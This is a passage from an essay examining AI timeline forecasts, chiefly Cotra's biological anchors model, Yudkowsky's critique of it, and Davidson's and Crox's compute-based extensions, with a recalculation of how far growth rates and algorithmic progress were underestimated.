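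Gundlach and colleagues accounted for much of the rest with experiments at several sizes. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Transformers, the design behind current language models, process many tokens at once during training. The experiments showed that the transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. With this effect included, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

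Suppose an old method's avoidable error is proportional to *C*^−0.10 and a new method's to *C*^−0.12. These exponents are made up, and *C* is compute measured in multiples of the amount at which the two methods do equally well. To match the new method, the old one needs *C*^1.2, so the new method saves a factor of

*C*^1.2 / *C* = *C*^0.2.

With 1,000 units of compute, the saving is 4-fold, with a million it is 16-fold, and with a billion it is 63-fold. How much more efficient the new method is therefore depends on how much compute the user has.

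The gains therefore cannot be divided into separate shares for hardware and software. The transformer would have brought little benefit on the computers of 1998, and the largest computers of 2023 would have achieved much less with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small models have gained far less from better algorithms than people had assumed. Their result also suggests that measured algorithmic progress would slow if the growth of compute slowed.

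Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay had argued over the same question in 2021. Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, held that forecasters should use compute, labour and time together but give compute the most attention, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort put into AI had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of discoveries. She asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let an old search method match AlphaGo, or let a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program with scripted replies, compete with GPT-3.

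Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm keeps improving over some range of compute and then yields steeply diminishing returns, and that a new algorithm helps mostly by extending that range. This fits the history of Go before and after Monte Carlo tree search. Kosoy still found it suspicious that progress should stay smooth across such different algorithms. Smooth progress requires someone to find the next algorithm at about the time the last one reaches the end of its range, and in Go finding the next one took decades.

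### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the most influential successor to Moravec's forecast. She estimated the total operations needed to train a human-level mind, whereas Moravec had estimated the speed needed to run one. She was forecasting *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model works in four steps.

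1. Estimate how much training compute transformative AI would need with the algorithms of 2020, as a range of possibilities with a probability for each.
2. Lower those requirements each year to allow for algorithmic progress.
3. Forecast the largest amount of compute that a developer could afford for one training run.
4. For each year, add up the probabilities of all the requirements that the developer could meet.

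The first step uses *biological anchors*, quantities from biology that suggest how much compute might be enough.

| Anchor | What would be enough | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The operations a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting hours to days | 30% |
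| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The operations of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The lifetime anchor follows from an estimate of the brain's speed. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. GPT-4 was trained with about 20 times that much compute, but it was not transformative in Cotra's sense. As with Moravec's supercomputer forecast, the hardware arrived without human-level AI.

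The evolution anchor is far higher. Most animals that have ever lived were tiny, mainly nematode worms. If about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ operations a second, a billion years of evolution comes to roughly 10⁴¹ operations. (Alexander's article gives 10⁴⁵, which seems to be a mistake.) Unlike Moravec's 10¹⁸ evolutionary tries, this figure includes the computation within each try. A machine as fast as Carlsmith's estimate of the brain would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years to perform that many operations.

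The neural network anchors carry nearly two thirds of the weight. They multiply three quantities:

training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle quantity is the *horizon*, the amount of experience the system needs to tell whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. A language model gets feedback after every token, so its horizon is very short. A system that learns to run companies might wait months to find out whether a decision was good. For example, if a network performs 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience and needs 10¹⁴ examples, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP with a one-second horizon, 10³³ with a horizon of 17 minutes, and 10³⁶ with a horizon of 12 days.

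Three growth terms then determine when a developer can afford the training:

- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years.
- The price of compute halves every two and a half years.
- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of American economic output.

From 2025 until spending nears its limit, these terms make effective compute grow by

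(1.26 to 1.41) × 1.32 × 1.41 = 2.3 to 2.6 times a year.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2052. She gave 2040 as a plausible aggressive estimate and 2090 as a plausible conservative one.

Cotra wrote in the report that she had given the algorithmic term the least thought. Her two main sources were the 16-month halving time from Hernandez and Brown and a 2013 study by Grace of six fields, which Christiano summarised for her as halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than most of this evidence suggested because nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure how its requirements were falling, whereas researchers can work directly on matching AlexNet. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to choose a different number.

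### The brain's 20 watts

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake. He objected that computers and brains use computation differently, so the amount of computation a brain does is no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive than the amount of power it uses. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because computers and brains use energy so differently.

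He divided the question into three factors, and not knowing any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. The first is how much computing power will be available each year, which forecasters can extrapolate from a graph. The second is how quickly knowledge about building minds will grow, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power people would need at each level of that knowledge, and he thought people knew almost nothing about this.

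Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. Neurons are slow, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel, whereas a chip can do billions of steps in sequence, each using the result of the last. He also estimated that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computation, and saw no reason to expect its software to be much closer to perfect. A designer who knew less might need far more operations than the brain, and the argument doesn't include a date for either possibility.

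The argument about the second and third factors is strong, and Moravec never answered it. But the comparison with watts goes too far. Jones and the researchers who measured scaling laws found that performance varies regularly with compute over many orders of magnitude, at least while the method stays the same. Power consumption predicts performance much less well, because chips from different decades do very different amounts of computation on the same 20 watts. The scaling laws don't give the level at which a machine matches people, which the biological anchors were supposed to supply.

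Defenders of Cotra's report replied that it estimated when an expensive, unimaginative method would become affordable, without assuming that developers would copy the brain. A cleverer method, they argued, could only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable way to get a rough latest date, but it depends on the unimaginative method working. Kosoy accepted the anchors as upper limits only on the assumption that people can find algorithms as good as evolution's. And most people used 2052 as a median, which is different from a latest date.

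In his comments on the essay, Christiano objected to its subtitle, *The Trick That Never Works*. He wrote that anyone who makes that claim should compare the method with some alternative, and that forecasts based on biology seemed to him to have done relatively well. This is a fair defense of Moravec's date for cheap hardware, which turned out to be close, but it doesn't support his date for the software.

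Yudkowsky gave no competing date, but he expected AI sooner than Cotra's median. As Alexander explains the argument, people would be working hard on new methods, and if the existing ones were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better one first.

### A feedback loop, and Crox's recalculation

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. In his model, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms along the way, and its success attracts more investment. According to Alexander, adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

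In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model. The version he started from predicted AI capable of automating the whole economy by about 2040. He made two changes, and his results show the effect of each.

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | about 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for full automation | 2032 |
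| Both changes | late 2028 |

Davidson's settings had effective compute growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Crox got a faster rate, roughly a factor of 12 a year, by combining Epoch AI's findings that the physical compute in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were improving about threefold a year.

The second change rests on much weaker evidence. Crox guessed that models from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. He estimated that such models had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, measured against 2022 algorithms. In Davidson's model, going from 1 to 100 percent automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so going from 2.5 to 100 percent takes an increase of about 200,000 times. Full automation would therefore take 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with the 10³⁶ that Davidson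 had set.

Crox supported the 2.5 percent with tests of how well models did short research tasks and with interviews of researchers, but he acknowledged that the true share was very uncertain. He considered values from 1 to 10 percent, and said that it might lie outside even that range. He also used separate calculations, without the full feedback loop, to produce three scenarios:

- In the central one, full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028.
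- In the aggressive one, 2024 models could already automate 10 percent of research tasks, and full automation arrives by the end of 2026.
- In the conservative one, they could automate 1 percent, progress slows sharply, and full automation arrives around 2035.

His overall average was 2030. In the central scenario, he assumed that growth would slow, because at the existing rate a single leading company's data centres would cost close to $1 trillion soon after 2030. The aggressive scenario has little time left to come true.

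### How much of the error was algorithmic

Alexander reviewed Cotra's model in February 2026. He thinks she was right about most of the difficult things. Progress came mainly from larger training runs, the scaling laws mostly held, and spending and chip prices grew about as she had expected. He blames the late date mostly on her assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year. Epoch AI's estimate is 200 percent, or a factor of three. He writes that correcting that number alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones.

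He says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year and that it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. But he also gives 3.6 as the actual growth of physical compute, which he multiplies by 3.0 for algorithmic progress to get 10.7. Crox's own text, however, gives 2.5 for the forecast, and Cotra's growth terms from 2025 onwards imply nearly the same rate.

Cotra's median date also supports the lower number. Alexander describes the gap between 2020's models and AGI, or AI with general human-level abilities, as about twelve orders of magnitude. At steady growth by a factor of *g* per year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀ *g* years.

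| Effective compute grows each year by | Basis | Years needed | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Forecast, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | Forecast, according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.2 times | Crox's forecast with only physical compute corrected | 17 | 2037 |
| 5.8 times | Crox's forecast with only algorithms corrected | 16 | 2036 |
| 12 times | Both corrected | 11 | 2031 |

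Growth of 2.5 times a year gives a date of 2050, close to Cotra's median, while growth of 3.6 times a year gives a date about ten years too early. The 3.6 figure may describe the first few years of her forecast, when she expected spending to rise quickly, or Alexander may have repeated the wrong number.

Underestimated algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in the growth rate (on a logarithmic scale) if the forecast was 3.6, but only a little over half if it was 2.5. In the second case, correcting physical compute alone would have moved the date almost as far as correcting algorithmic progress alone. Alexander is right that fixing the algorithmic term gets close to current forecasts, but that term was probably not the only large mistake.

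He also writes that Crox reached 2030 by recalculating Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers. But in Crox's own results, those numbers alone give late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from Crox's guess about how much AI research the models of 2024 could automate.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whose point Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, found a problem that changing the growth rate would not fix. Cotra needed to know how much less efficient the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain. She estimated a factor of about 300, give or take ten, partly by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, so someone who used them in 2000 would have got about the same factor for that year's algorithms.

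The two estimates cannot both be right if algorithms improved between them. At Cotra's rate, twenty years of progress cuts the computing requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If algorithms instead become three times as efficient each year, the factor is about 3.5 billion. The correction that Alexander recommends makes this problem worse, because the faster algorithms improve, the more it matters which year's algorithms the anchors describe.

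A critic replying to Alexander on LessWrong argued that the method itself had failed, not just one of its inputs. Rough estimates work well when every input is roughly known. If five inputs are each off by about a factor of two, in random directions, the product is typically off by 2^√5, or less than five. But an input that the forecaster has no way to estimate can be wrong by any amount, and averaging several guesses about it hides the ignorance without reducing it. The critic saw the nematodes as a sign of this, since the number of operations inside worms has no obvious connection with how hard it is to design a mind. Alexander had answered that the extreme anchors cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the result. The critic objected that if a method produces absurd extremes, there is little reason to trust its middle estimates.

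The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Alexander thinks it hasn't, and considers the models that reason at length, which appeared in 2024, too small a change to count. According to the LessWrong reply, they are exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky meant, because they let GPT-5 improve on GPT-4 with far less than the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. One reader countered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, except in narrow fields. It cost far less than a person on AISI's hacking tasks, but those tasks suit it unusually well.

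Cotra's horizon is how long a system waits for feedback during training, which is different from the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Language models learned most of what they know from feedback on single tokens, and can still work for hours. Alexander says that models can now do tasks that take people hours, and that this rules out the short-horizon anchor because AGI will need more than seconds of planning. If anything, the success of models trained on such short feedback counts in favour of the anchors that require less training compute.

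A less charitable explanation for the late date is that social pressure pushed Cotra toward a respectable forecast, and that she would have adjusted another input if the algorithmic one had made the date too early. Alexander considered this explanation but came to doubt it, because Cotra had found only one study that measured what she needed. In 2022, before ChatGPT made such dates common, she also brought her own median forward to 2040.

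Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had made a more useful criticism early on. Cotra gave a range of values for the compute requirement but single values for the halving times, so her result looked more certain than it was. It gave a chance of under 10 percent that AI would arrive by about 2030. If she had let the rate of algorithmic progress range from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, her range of dates would have extended much earlier.

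So far, all of these verdicts compare one forecast with later ones, because nobody has built a machine that can do all the work people do. A median of 2052 could still turn out to be right. Only the assumed growth rates can be checked now, and they were too low. The compute requirement remains a guess. Crox's correction to it, the most influential one, lowered it based on what existing models could do and drew little on biology.
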